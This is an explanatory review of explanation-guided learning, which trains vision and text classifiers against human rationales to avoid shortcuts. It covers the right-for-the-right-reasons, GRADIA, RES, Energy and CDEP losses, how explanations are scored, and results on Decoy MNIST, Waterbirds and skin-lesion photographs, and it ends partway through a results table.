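# Explanation-guided learning in vision and language: applications and open directions

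## Training a model through its explanations

Explanation-guided learning is a family of methods that train neural networks using explanations of their outputs as well as the correct labels. Ordinary supervised training adjusts a network's parameters until its predictions match the labels on its training inputs. Explanation-guided learning also takes an explanation of the network's output, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most, and uses it to correct the network, usually by comparing it with a rationale, the part of the input that a person marks as evidence for the right answer. The idea predates deep learning. In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko trained text classifiers on passages that annotators had marked. Most of the work is recent, however. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 150 publications, the majority from 2018 or later.

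Models are trained through their explanations because a model can make correct predictions for bad reasons. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model that was meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to treat first. It learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. This was true in the hospital records because patients with asthma had received better care from the start. Asthma itself raises the risk, so a hospital that relied on the model would have given low priority to some of its most endangered patients.

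Asthma was a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Neither adding more records from the same hospitals nor testing on records held back from training would have exposed it, because those records contain the same pattern. The error shows only when someone inspects what drives the predictions, or when the model is run on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, which is a form of distribution shift.

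### The objective

Gao and colleagues write the general training objective as a sum of three terms:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}(f(X),Y)\;+\;\alpha\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(g(f,X,Y),\hat M\big)\;+\;\beta\,\Omega\big(g(f,X,Y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $X$ the inputs and $Y$ the labels. The label loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is typically cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The explainer $g$ takes the network and an example and returns an explanation. The explanation loss $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far that explanation is from the rationale $\hat M$. The last term, explanation regularization, needs no rationale. It penalizes explanations that lack some general property, such as relying on few features. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of these two added terms,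 and setting both to zero gives ordinary training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses the most common form, which leaves out the regularization term.

The explanation depends on $\theta$, so training can change the network's parameters in order to change its explanation. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe how a model works, then forcing them to match what experts know should bring the model itself closer to that knowledge. The argument depends on that condition, and Dembinsky and colleagues find that explanations can improve a good deal while behaviour hardly changes.

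The two losses don't necessarily conflict. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), a classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) reduced both together and ended with about the same validation accuracy as an unguided one. That result covers only one disease and one weight, $\alpha = 0.25$. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretations are Useful* that a wrong or biased rationale gives a wrong or biased model, just as a wrong label does.

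A rationale can cover one example or a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues use the term global guidance for training that averages the explanations over many examples and compares the average with a single list of how much each feature should count. Writing one list takes little work, but the average depends on which examples go into it. Local guidance gives each example its own rationale, so it can mark a patch of sky as relevant in one photograph and irrelevant in the next, but it takes far more labour. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) identifies the scarcity of real datasets with explanations as a limit on the approach.

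### Kinds of explanation and ways to use them

The simplest explanation to supervise is the input gradient, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each input feature. A large value means that a small change to that feature would have a large effect on the output. The input gradient is an attribution, an explanation that gives every feature a score, and for an image the scores form a saliency map. It is also much faster to compute than LIME, a popular alternative that makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's predictions on them and fits a simple model to the results. On small images of digits, Ross and colleagues timed LIME at 1.54 seconds per explanation and the gradient at 0.000045 seconds. LIME is too slow for training, which needs a new explanation for every example at every step.

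Many vision methods use Grad-CAM because single pixels mean little to a person. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer of a convolutional network by how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on it, then adds up the weighted maps. The result is a heat map of regions, about as coarse as the boxes and outlines that annotators draw.

For text, many methods supervise attention, the weights a network uses to combine its internal representations of the words. These weights are easy to read off but also easy to misinterpret, because each word's representation already contains information from its neighbours by the time the network applies them. A high weight on "not" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself influenced the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, contrasts attention with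 models that select words outright. In these models, one part selects passages and another predicts the label from those passages alone. The selected text is therefore a faithful account of what the predictor used, but it doesn't explain why the selector picked it.

An explanation can also be a sentence that an additional text generator produces alongside the label. The sentence can give a reason that highlighted words cannot, such as a common-sense fact missing from the input, but it is less closely tied to the prediction than a gradient is. Explanations can also use concepts, which are human-level ideas such as a colour or an object part. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes methods that locate a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations and then measure how much the prediction depends on it.

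Any type of explanation can be used in training in one of three ways. One of them, explanation supervision, compares the explanation with a human rationale. The two are hard to compare because the model's scores are continuous while human annotations are usually binary, and annotators miss parts of objects or outline them loosely. Some losses therefore ignore disagreement up to a threshold and penalize only the excess.

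Explanation regularization does not use a rationale. Besides sparsity, researchers have encouraged smoothness (neighbouring pixels should get similar scores) and stability (similar inputs should get similar explanations). A variant trains the model to produce explanations closer to those of another trained model, but it may also reproduce that model's flaws.

Data augmentation uses importance scores to build new training inputs. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, amplifying the evidence means training on $X' = X(\gamma + \lambda g)$, and masking it means training on $X' = X(\gamma - g)$, where $g$ now holds a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. When amplifying with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, a pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes 0.808 if its score is 1 and 0.008 if its score is 0. Setting $\gamma$ to zero and using a human mask for $g$ gives foreground-only training, in which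 the input contains only the rationale. Some papers call this objective "Sufficiency", but it is unrelated to the sufficiency score defined below. When the evidence is masked out, the network is usually trained to make uncertain predictions.

Augmentation does not need an explanation from the model when a human mask supplies the scores. Unlike an explanation loss, which changes the explainer's output, augmentation changes the evidence the network can learn from.

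### Right for the right reasons

The explanation loss that much later work builds on comes from Ross and colleagues:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}$$

The index $n$ runs over examples, $d$ over input features and $k$ over classes, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The last term is the ordinary penalty on large parameters. The mask $A$ is 1 where the annotator marks a feature as *irrelevant* and 0 elsewhere, which is the reverse of a rationale. Gao and colleagues call it the "ground-truth explanation mask" when they restate the loss, but anyone who took that name literally and used a rationale as the mask would train the network to ignore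 the right evidence.

Ross and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarging them on relevant ones. First, far from the decision boundary (where the predicted class changes), even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient, since no small change would alter the prediction. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant one is zero.

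A model with two inputs shows what the sum over classes inside the penalty does. A logistic model predicts the positive class with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$. The input is $(1,1)$, the true class is positive, and the second feature is a shortcut. Weights $(1,3)$ and $(4,0)$ both give $p = 0.982$, so the label loss is the same, although the first model relies mostly on the shortcut and the second ignores it.

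Suppose the penalty used only the log probability of the true class. The derivative of that log probability with respect to the shortcut is $(1-p)w_2$. For weights $(1,3)$, this is $0.018 \times 3 = 0.054$, and its square is about 0.003. The original penalty sums the log probabilities of both classes, so the derivative is $(1-2p)w_2 = -2.89$ and its square is about 8.4. For the good model, the square is 0 in both cases.

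The factor $1-p$ makes the true-class penalty shrink. A log probability cannot rise above zero, so it flattens out as the model grows confident, and then no feature appears to matter, including the shortcut. Doubling the weights to $(2,6)$ doubles the model's dependence on the shortcut, but the true-class penalty falls by a factor of about 700. The summed penalty rises from 8.4 to about 36, because the log probability of the wrong class keeps dropping steeply. Holding the shortcut's weight at 3 and varying only the confidence gives the following values.

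| Probability of true class | Penalty, true class only | Penalty, summed over classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 0.982 | 0.003 | 8.4 |
| 0.999 | 0.00001 | 9.0 |

The summed form also has a gap, because the two derivatives cancel when two classes are equally likely. In practice, Ross and colleagues found it only slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone, and otherwise comparable. One likely reason is that they usually set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000. At that weight, even a penalty of 0.003 adds about 3 to the loss, far more than the example's label loss of 0.018.

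Their best-known test uses MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test set. To make Decoy MNIST, they put a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so zeros had a white square and nines a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random. On Decoy MNIST, the same network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test set. When they set $A$ to 1 on the squares and trained again, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

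The result is clean, but the problem strongly favored the method. The annotation gave the exact location of the shortcut, and the shortcut didn't cover any of the digit. Painting over the corners would presumably have worked as well. Ross and colleagues reasonably prefer a soft penalty to deletion because human masks may be imprecise, but the masks in this experiment were perfect.

The penalty can work with few annotations, which matters in practice. On toy images with two equally good rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalizing reliance on the corners made it switch to the top-row rule. This required annotating about 5% of the training images, or only 50 images (0.2%) when every training batch included some annotated ones.

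They also tried a procedure that doesn't need masks. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as off limits, trains another model, and repeats. On the decoy digits, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline, though an expert still has to judge which model bases its predictions on the best reasons.

If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the label and explanation terms are of similar size. An error of a factor of ten does little harm, but a much larger value makes the label loss negligible, and the model's predictions become no better than chance. The loss also increases memory use, because minimizing a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues note that this more than doubles the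 memory needed for a given network and batch.

### Scoring an explanation

Researchers can test whether guidance made a model more robust by measuring its accuracy on shifted data or its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To evaluate the explanations themselves, DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is how closely an explanation agrees with a human rationale, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output.

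Gao and colleagues make the same distinction and call plausibility "alignment", but their medical example of faithfulness is about whether an explanation matches the reasoning of human experts, which is plausibility. If a model relies on a ruler at the edge of a skin photograph, a faithful explanation would highlight the ruler, even though a dermatologist would consider it irrelevant.

The usual plausibility score is intersection over union (IoU). If a person marks 10 words, the model marks 8, and 6 words are in both sets, the two sets together cover $10 + 8 - 6 = 12$ words, so IoU is $6/12 = 0.5$. Precision, the share of the model's words that the person also marked, is $6/8 = 0.75$. Recall, the share of the person's words that the model also marked, is $6/10 = 0.6$. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues also use IoU to decide whether a whole passage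 counts as found. They require an IoU above 0.5, so the passage in this example would not count. For explanations that give each word a score, they use the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how highly the human-marked words rank.

Faithfulness scores measure how a model's prediction changes when words are deleted from the input. Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.40 when the words in its explanation are removed. The comprehensiveness score is the drop, $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$, and higher is better. If only those words are kept, the probability is 0.85, so the sufficiency score is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$, and lower is better. When every word has a score, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the deletion for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

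Both scores depend on how much of the text the explanation highlights. A model that marks nearly the whole text gets a sufficiency score near zero and a high comprehensiveness score without having explained anything. Removing key words also makes a text unnatural, and the model's response may partly reflect that. DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

An explanation can agree better with human rationales yet reflect the model less faithfully. DeYoung and colleagues explained the same film-review classifier in several ways. Attention agreed better with the human rationales than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on the precision-recall measure), but LIME scored better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), which measures how much the classifier's confidence in its prediction falls when the highlighted words are removed.

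### Directions named in 2024

Outside vision and language, researchers have applied explanation guidance to gene-expression data, to the properties of molecules and to predictions of whether offenders will commit further crimes. Gao and colleagues name four areas for future work, one of which is fairness, accountability and transparency. No dataset represents every group and circumstance evenly, so a model trained for accuracy will learn associations that people would reject, such as treating a snowboard as evidence that its owner is a man. Explanation guidance would let people correct such associations. Gao and colleagues concede that researchers still dispute when human reasoning improves a model's accuracy and when it reduces it.

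Explanations might also help in adversarial learning, the study of small, deliberate changes to an input that can bring a model's accuracy close to zero. Most such attacks shift the regions that a model relies on, so an unusual explanation might reveal an attack. But the shift can be too slight for a person to notice, so Gao and colleagues call for signals beyond the attention map.

Gao and colleagues treat continual and active learning together. Continual learning updates a trained model on new data while trying to preserve what it already does well, and active learning lets the system choose which examples a person should annotate next. They found no settled answer on when to retrain from scratch and when to update. There has since been some progress on choosing examples. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), active selection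 came close to the accuracy of full explanation supervision with less than 20% of the training data. Gupta and Narayanan use the term "explanatory interactive learning" for the related practice in which people give feedback on explanations during training.

The remaining area is contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of one input alike and different inputs differently. It needs no rationales when applied to explanations, so Gao and colleagues expected it to extend explanation-guided learning to fields where annotation is scarce. But someone must still decide which explanations should be similar, and without rationales there is little basis for that decision. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) raises a similar concern that annotation-free guidance based on gradient masking or stability constraints can settle on meaningless regions of an image.

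## Everyday photographs: people, scenes and objects

Ordinary photographs are convenient for testing explanation guidance because anyone can outline a person or a pair of glasses and see when a heat map highlights a kitchen counter instead. In their survey, Gao and colleagues compare six methods on four binary classification tasks: whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, whether a scene is nature or city, whether a person is wearing glasses, and whether an X-ray of baggage contains a prohibited item. The rationales are hand-marked regions for gender and scenes, existing segmentations of eyes and glasses for the faces, and bounding boxes for the baggage.

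Each task had only 100 training images, to simulate a project that cannot obtain many annotations. The test sets held 700 images for gender, 700 for scenes, 392 for glasses and 5,298 for baggage. The two best methods, GRADIA and RES, both compare a heat map with a human-annotated mask, but they handle flaws in the mask very differently.

### Matching a heat map to an outline

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced GRADIA in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*. The method computes a Grad-CAM map, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and compares it with a mask that is 1 where the annotator wants the network to look and 0 elsewhere. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between the two. A pixel inside the annotator's outline with a score of 0.6 has a loss of 0.4, and a pixel outside it with a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.3.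 They considered squared differences but found them more sensitive to careless outlines, particularly at the borders.

The original procedure also sorts images by whether the prediction is correct and whether a person finds the map reasonable. It can weight the two losses differently in each group. For example, it can put most of the weight on the explanation loss when the prediction is correct but the map is unreasonable.

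GRADIA takes the mask at its word. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, instead allow for loose and incomplete outlines. In one of their examples, the annotator outlines several wildflowers and misses one. Their loss, with the slack written as $s$, is

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\max\{0,\;\|(\hat M-H)\cdot\mathbb 1(H\neq 0)\|-s\}\;+\;d\big(M\cdot\mathbb 1(H\neq 0),\;h_\phi\cdot\mathbb 1(H\neq 0)\big)$$

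$H$ is 1 for pixels marked relevant, −1 for pixels marked irrelevant and 0 for unmarked ones. $M$ is the heat map, and $\hat M$ is the heat map thresholded to 1 or −1. With a slack of 0.1 in the first term, a disagreement of 0.08 adds no penalty and one of 0.15 adds a penalty of 0.05. The second term measures the distance $d$ between the heat map and $h_\phi$, a smoothed copy of the annotation in which pixels near a boundary get intermediate values. RES can smooth the annotation with a fixed blur or learn the smoothing with a few convolutional layers trained alongside the classifier.

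The indicator $\mathbb 1(H\neq 0)$ removes unmarked pixels from both terms, so the loss does not penalize the network for using the flower that the annotator missed. However, the loss also reduces the importance of background pixels only where someone has marked them as irrelevant. Learned smoothing adds another risk, because training can reduce the second term by moving the target towards the heat map instead of moving the heat map towards the target. The first term limits this because it uses the raw annotation.

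### A hundred training images

The survey's experiments start from two pretrained convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. GRADIA, RES and SGT use ResNet50. SGT uses no human masks and is meant to make gradients less noisy. The right-for-the-right-reasons loss and CDEP, which penalizes a different kind of importance score, use VGG16. Each cell below gives accuracy, AUC and IoU, in that order, from three runs.

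| Network and training | Gender | Nature or city | Glasses | Baggage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, labels only | 0.680 / 0.664 / 0.147 | 0.947 / 0.965 / 0.397 | 0.991 / 0.999 / 0.134 | 0.961 / 0.992 / 0.195 |
| ResNet50, GRADIA | 0.695 / 0.764 / 0.243 | 0.952 / 0.987 / 0.378 | 0.990 / 0.999 / 0.375 | 0.974 / 0.997 / 0.213 |
| ResNet50, RES | 0.690 / 0.744 / 0.240 | 0.956 / 0.988 / 0.435 | 0.991 / 0.999 / 0.302 | 0.962 / 0.995 / 0.235 |
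| ResNet50, SGT | 0.645 / 0.687 / 0.044 | 0.937 / 0.985 / 0.056 | 0.996 / 0.999 / 0.292 | 0.962 / 0.993 / 0.062 |
| VGG16, labels only | 0.637 / 0.671 / 0.058 | 0.953 / 0.988 / 0.191 | 0.996 / 0.864 / 0.299 | 0.917 / 0.988 / 0.147 |
| VGG16, right for the right reasons | 0.624 / 0.628 / 0.091 | 0.953 / 0.987 / 0.224 | 0.994 / 0.999 / 0.332 | 0.950 / 0.995 / 0.155 |
| VGG16, CDEP | 0.628 / 0.635 / 0.100 | 0.934 / 0.952 / 0.127 | 0.996 / 0.999 / 0.042 | 0.959 / 0.992 / 0.061 |

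Accuracy and map quality did not always improve together. On gender, the hardest task, GRADIA improved both, raising accuracy from 0.680 to 0.695, AUC from 0.664 to 0.764 and IoU from 0.147 to 0.243. On VGG16, however, both guided networks agreed better with the human masks than the unguided one did but were less accurate (0.624 and 0.628 against 0.637). CDEP had the opposite effect on baggage, where accuracy rose from 0.917 to 0.959 while IoU fell from 0.147 to 0.061. On scenes, RES improved both IoU and accuracy, the latter from 0.947 to 0.956, whereas GRADIA improved accuracy slightly and lowered IoU.

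Most of the accuracy differences are too small to interpret. GRADIA's gain on gender is 10 or 11 photographs out of 700, and RES's gain on scenes is about six. The standard error of an accuracy near 0.68 on 700 images is about 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the gender gain. The survey doesn't report how much the results varied across the three runs.

The AUC gain of 0.100, however, is unlikely to come from a lucky test set, because the standard error is only about 0.02. A lucky training set is harder to rule out, since every model was trained on the same split. In the GRADIA study, Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ten random draws of training images and a smaller network, ResNet18. Guidance improved AUC by an average of 7.7% with one image per class, 5.8% with five, 3.3% with ten and 1.9% with fifty. At fifty per class, the training set had 100 images, the same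 number as the survey's, where the relative gain was 15%. The networks differ, so the GRADIA study does not replicate the survey's experiment, but its average over ten draws is a better guide to what a new project should expect.

With much more training data, the effect on accuracy nearly disappeared. The same study trained ResNet50 on 3,500 photographs of men and women, then fine-tuned it with and without corrected maps for 295 further images. Accuracy went from 82.13% to 82.93%, a difference of six photographs out of 750 that was not statistically significant. But IoU rose from 0.23 to 0.36, and the share of maps that a majority of three raters called reasonable rose from 45.2% to 81.6%.

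Guidance reduced the total number of errors only from 134 to 128, but the number of errors with a *reasonable* map rose from 33 to 94. It had mostly improved the maps for wrong answers without correcting the answers. Gao and colleagues noticed that guided maps tended to shrink, sometimes until they contained nothing a person could recognize, and they suspect that this caused some of the remaining errors.

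Even IoU can be a poor guide to which maps people find reasonable. The same study also tested Attention Branch Network, an earlier method that adds a separate branch to the network to produce the map. Training it on corrected maps raised IoU from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that raters found reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%. The maps had spread to cover more of the person but also more of the surrounding objects, and raters were told to reject any map that showed irrelevant objects.

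### Reading across the survey's rows

The methods in the survey's table can't be ranked directly, because they don't all use the same underlying network. On scenes, RES, which uses ResNet50, has an IoU of 0.435, while the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, which uses VGG16, has 0.224. But the unguided ResNet50 already led the unguided VGG16 by 0.206, so nearly all of the 0.211 gap existed before any explanations were supervised. The IoU scores are also computed from Grad-CAM maps, which GRADIA optimizes directly and CDEP does not. SENN, the sixth method, uses its own small network and has no unguided baseline, so its low accuracy (0.589 on gender) can't be used to judge the effect of guidance.

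The ranking of methods varies even when they use the same network. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which presents an annotation tool built around RES, cites a benchmark in which RES beat GRADIA. In the survey, RES leads on scenes, but GRADIA is slightly ahead on gender.

Some of the table's entries cannot be right. It lists the unguided VGG16 with an accuracy of 0.996 on glasses but an AUC of 0.864. The two classes are equally large, so if one threshold classifies 99.6% of faces correctly, nearly every positive must score above nearly every negative, and the AUC must be about 0.99 or higher.

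More broadly, the IoU column is inconsistent with the F1 column. For a single image, IoU equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so an F1 of 0.971 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.94. The survey reports that F1 for the unguided ResNet50 on glasses, but with an IoU of 0.134. The two columns must rest on different maps, thresholds or ways of averaging. Readers can still use the IoU scores to compare results within one network, but not as literal measures of overlap. The survey's text also reports that RES improves the baggage IoU to 0.101, while the table lists 0.235.

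The baggage results also show that highlighted regions can match the annotated masks better yet support the prediction less well on their own. GRADIA and RES both raised IoU, but the sufficiency score, for which lower is better, rose from 0.053 without guidance to 0.272 with GRADIA and 0.295 with RES. As with highlighted text, this score also depends on how much the map covers. In the examples Gao and colleagues examined in their survey, most models highlighted small objects in the bag that were not necessarily the prohibited ones, although these models were right about 96% of the time.

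### Boxes instead of outlines

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, examine which design choices matter when annotation has to be cheap. They use PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, two standard collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and they train the network to identify all of them. They mark objects with bounding boxes instead of outlines. Since a box always includes some background, the choice of loss matters more than it does with a careful outline.

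They compare four losses, which differ in what they demand on each side of the box.

| Loss | Inside the box | Outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference, as in GRADIA | Every pixel towards the maximum score | Every pixel towards zero |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Every pixel towards the maximum score | No demand |
| Right for the right reasons, generalized to any attribution | No demand | Every pixel towards zero |
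| Energy | A larger share of the total importance | A smaller share of the total importance |

The Energy loss, which the paper proposes, is the negative of the energy-based pointing game (EPG) score, the fraction of all positive importance that falls inside the box. If the positive scores in a map add up to 10 and pixels in the box account for 6, EPG is 60%. The loss is the same whether those 6 are concentrated on a cat's face or spread over the whole animal.

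The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and classification, and the absolute difference gave the best trade-off for IoU. Both results are unsurprising, because the Energy loss is EPG with its sign changed and the absolute difference rewards filling the box. Rao and colleagues also ran a more independent test on VOC images with exact object outlines, which the losses did not use. They measured how much of the importance inside each box lay on the object itself, and the Energy loss beat the absolute difference for every network and layer they tried.

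They also varied the explanation method and the depth at which they applied the loss. An ordinary ResNet-50 used the input multiplied by its gradient. A variant called 𝒳-DNN used integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the input. B-cos networks compute each output as a weighted sum of the input pixels, so the explanation comes from the model's own computation. With guidance at the input layer on VOC, the best EPG was 55.8% for the ordinary network, 62.3% for 𝒳-DNN and 71.7% for B-cos. The corresponding F1 scores for classification were 69.0%, 68.9% and 79.4%.

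B-cos also had the best maps before guidance, and each explanation method had its own network, so these figures compare combinations of network and method, not explanation methods alone. All three networks could be guided at the final layer. For B-cos, guiding an intermediate layer made the input-level maps about as good as guiding the input directly did, and training ran 1.7 times as fast.

Guidance usually reduced classification performance somewhat. The clearest exception was an 𝒳-DNN that gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. But these results are favourable selections from many candidates. For each configuration, the study trained with three loss weights and kept every checkpoint that no other checkpoint beat on F1, EPG and IoU at once.

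Accuracy drops because the test photographs contain the same associations as the training photographs. If bicycles appear with riders in both, a network that ignores the rider loses useful evidence. The same reasoning may explain GRADIA's flat accuracy on 3,500 photographs, since its test images came from the same collection as its training images.

The maps improved even when few images had box annotations. Boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs) raised EPG by up to 23.0 points, with a 0.3-point drop in F1. IoU rose by only 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. With so few boxes, the explanation loss needs a larger weight to have any effect, and Rao and colleagues increased the weight a hundredfold for the Energy loss.

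They also deliberately made the boxes less precise, enlarging them by 10, 25 and 50% during training. The Energy loss was almost unaffected, while results with the absolute difference got steadily worse. An enlarged box contains more background and, as the table of demands shows, the absolute difference requires the network to treat that background as important, whereas the Energy loss only permits it. RES handles imprecise annotation by adding slack and smoothing, while the Energy loss gets much of the same protection from its weaker constraint.

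### Birds on misleading backgrounds

All the tests so far draw training and test photographs from the same source, but Waterbirds-100 does not. In its training set, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicts the label perfectly. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for a random 1% of the training images. They chose checkpoints using validation images with the same shortcut as the training data, so that no information about the test set influenced the selection.

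The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over four runs for guided networks and two for unguided ones. Every network scored above 96% on birds that matched their background, so the table gives only the mismatched groups and the overall accuracy.

| Network and guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, Energy loss at input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
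| Ordinary ResNet-50, none | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Energy loss at input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Energy loss at final layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

The study's headline result is that guidance raised the B-cos network's "worst-group" accuracy, measured on waterbirds on land, from 43.4% to 56.1%. But this network was less accurate on landbirds on water, both before and after guidance. Its accuracy on that group rose by only about three points, to 40.4%. With two classes, a figure below 50% means the network still followed the background more often than the bird.

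The ordinary ResNet-50 did considerably better with guidance at its final layer. Accuracy on both mismatched groups exceeded 50%, and overall accuracy rose by more than seven points. The results varied substantially between runs (by 7.0 points for landbirds on water and 5.5 for waterbirds on land), but they are the study's strongest evidence that a few boxes can change what a network relies on. They also suggest that the quality of a method's maps is a poor basis for choosing it. B-cos had by far the best localization on VOC but gained less here, and guiding the ordinary network at its input lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land.

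In a reversed version of the task, which serves as a control, the network has to name the background, and the rationale is the region outside the box. The Energy loss at the input raised B-cos's overall accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%, so guidance can direct a network towards the background as well as the bird. The ordinary network again did badly with guidance at the input, and its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.1%.

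### Larger pretrained models

All the networks in these experiments are small by current standards, although Rao and colleagues' models had all been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Rao and colleagues also tested one small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On VOC, it showed the same pattern as the convolutional networks, with the Energy loss best for EPG and the absolute difference best for IoU. The bird experiments used only versions of ResNet-50.

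Rao and colleagues cite a 2022 study that extended guidance to ImageNet and found that its benefits could scale. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to steer vision transformers away from spurious correlations. It is still unclear whether the gains measured on small networks persist in large pretrained vision models, and the answer may differ between gains when labels are scarce and gains from avoiding shortcuts. GRADIA's advantage shrank from 7.7% to 1.9% as labelled images became less scarce, and better pretraining could shrink it further by reducing the number of labels a network needs. But when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the fine-tuning data, those labels don't train even a well-pretrained network to rely on the bird rather than the water.

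## Medical images: skin lesions, X-rays and lung scans

Doctors already produce much of the annotation that explanation guidance needs. A radiologist who diagnoses cancer from a CT scan (a stack of X-ray slices through the body) may outline the suspicious area to support the diagnosis, and Gao and colleagues treat that outline as a human explanation. Labelled scans are scarce, particularly for rare diseases, so any extra information an expert can add to each one is useful.

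Medical images also contain many shortcuts. Hospitals use different scanners, stamp different tags on X-rays and leave rulers or plasters in skin photographs. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a network can predict illness by recognizing the hospital. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner.

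### Plasters beside benign lesions

The skin-cancer photographs of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration contain an unusually clear shortcut. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch, such as a plaster, beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of these photographs, 19,372 of them benign, to test a method called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP).

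A standard algorithm divided each photograph into segments, and a rule identified as patches those whose colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. This saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to outline the patches by hand. However, the rule would need rewriting for patients with darker skin, because it could mistake the skin itself for a patch.

CDEP scores a patch as a whole. Contextual decomposition splits the network's logits, its outputs before they become probabilities, into two parts:

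$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$$

$\beta$ is the contribution of the patch and $\gamma$ is the contribution of everything else. The method separates the patch from the rest of the image at the input and carries both parts through the network layer by layer. Suppose the patch adds 3 to the input of some unit and the rest subtracts 1. The unit passes on 2, which the method splits into 3 from the patch and −1 from the rest. Unlike an input gradient, $\beta$ also captures how the pixels of the patch act together.

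The explanation loss compares $\beta$ with the importance that the user wants the region to have:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-e_{i,S}\rVert_1$$

The index $S$ runs over the marked regions of image $i$, and the target $e$ is zero for a patch. Before the comparison, Rieger and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The softmax has to run over the pair $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for the penalty to work, because if it ran over the classes, the values would always add up to 1 and their distance from zero would never change. For example, a network with $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=-1$ and a network with $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=2$ both produce a logit of 2, but the patch's share is 0.98 in the first and 0.12 in the second, so training favours the second.

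CDEP computes the decomposition in the forward pass, so it avoids taking the gradient of a gradient and needs little extra memory. It also works when the early layers are frozen. Rieger and colleagues trained only the final, fully connected layers of a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all |
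|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, patched training images removed | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
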